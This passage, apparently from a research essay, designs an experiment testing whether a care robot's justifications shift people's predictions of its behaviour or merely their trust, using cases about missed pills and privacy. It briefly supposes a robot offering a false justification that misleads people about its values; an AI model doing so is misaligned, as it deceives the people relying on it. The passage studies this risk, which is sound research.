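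The experiment would also need a group that hears only the causal explanation about the missed pills. If the justification raises trust but both groups make the same predictions, it has changed approval but not understanding. If it also moves predictions towards the stated norm, people have taken it as information about the robot's values. That would strengthen both the case for faithful justifications and the worry about persuasion, because a false justification would then mislead people about those values. Researchers therefore also have to check whether the robot follows the stated norm in cases where its other possible motives would lead it to act differently.

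Such an experiment is feasible even if each participant answers only one prediction question. Phillips and Malle averaged about 1,200 people per experiment, enough for seven groups of 170.

Researchers could then show participants what the robot did in the new cases and ask them to rate their trust again. People who treat a justification as a commitment should lose trust in the payer-first robot when it tells the daughter about the card game. If participants' trust stays the same, it doesn't depend on whether the robot acts on its stated values.

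People who disagree with the robot's priorities would be especially informative. If someone who puts privacy before health understands that the robot does the opposite, she should expect it to report the next missed pill, and she should be less willing to tell it about one. If she instead trusts the robot more after hearing its justification and would now confide in it, she has not understood the explanation.
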